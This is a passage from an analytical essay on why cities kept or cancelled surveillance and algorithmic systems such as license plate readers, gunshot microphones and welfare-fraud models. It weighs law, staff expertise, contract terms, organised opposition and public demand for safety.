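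This fits the contrast between Hangzhou, which kept adding functions to its platform, and Barcelona, which wrote a protocol for buying algorithms. It is also a good reply to the claim that the autonomous city is inevitable. But a study of how people talk about AI can overstate the differences in what cities do. For example, Barcelona talked about sovereignty but kept renewing its Microsoft licences.

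Some outcomes resulted directly from law. After Washington State passed a privacy law restricting plate readers, Spokane County deactivated nearly 100 cameras in April 2026, and Winona Radio reports that another county and three cities followed. Lawmakers in at least 16 states introduced bills on plate readers that year, and three states passed them. But most cancellations happened where no new law required them. Courts and legislation probably matter most to people who can't win a local vote, such as the Dutch welfare claimants whose allies went to court over SyRI.

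Skilled staff do more to explain whether a system works than whether it survives. The Chicago study that found no benefit from sensors or cameras also found that police solved more non-fatal shootings where they had support centres, in which staff bring the technologies together. According to the University of Chicago Crime Lab's evaluation of these centres, specialised staff and close work with prosecutors explain their successful adoption, but measuring their effect on solved cases needs better data. In Amsterdam, expertise instead counted against the system, because staff tested the model well enough to see that it should be dropped.

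Contract terms mostly determined when a system ended and what else ended with it. San Diego lost its streetlight cameras along with its plate readers because one contract covered both, and Barcelona had to wait for old agreements to expire. Toronto's contract let either side leave, which helped Sidewalk Labs more than its critics.

Organised opposition, and especially its timing, explains more. Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026) connects residents' campaigns with the Trump administration's immigration crackdown. Plate readers had been spreading for years by then, with no sudden change in what they could record about drivers, but people's ideas about who might search the records had changed. By August, Congress was also considering cutting funding, according to Laperruque's *Unless Flock is Reined In, Mass Video Surveillance Will Grow*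 (2026).

Public demand for safety best explains the Chicago case, where gun violence is concentrated and frightening and the microphones don't record where people drive. It also helps explain Rio, but it doesn't explain why plate readers, which are also meant to improve safety and have better evidence behind them, lost so much support in the same year.

The most likely reason is that plate readers expose nearly everybody. A retired Republican in Texas and an immigrant in California both have cars, and both can imagine an official looking up their journeys. The people under Chicago's microphones, in Rotterdam's files or at Xinjiang's checkpoints were a minority of the population, and most voters had little to fear from those systems. London doesn't fit this explanation well, since its cameras scan everyone who walks past and most people in England and Wales still approve. The Met immediately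 deletes the face data of people who aren't on its watchlist, while Flock's customers have usually kept records of everyone's movements for a month, and that may be enough to explain the difference.
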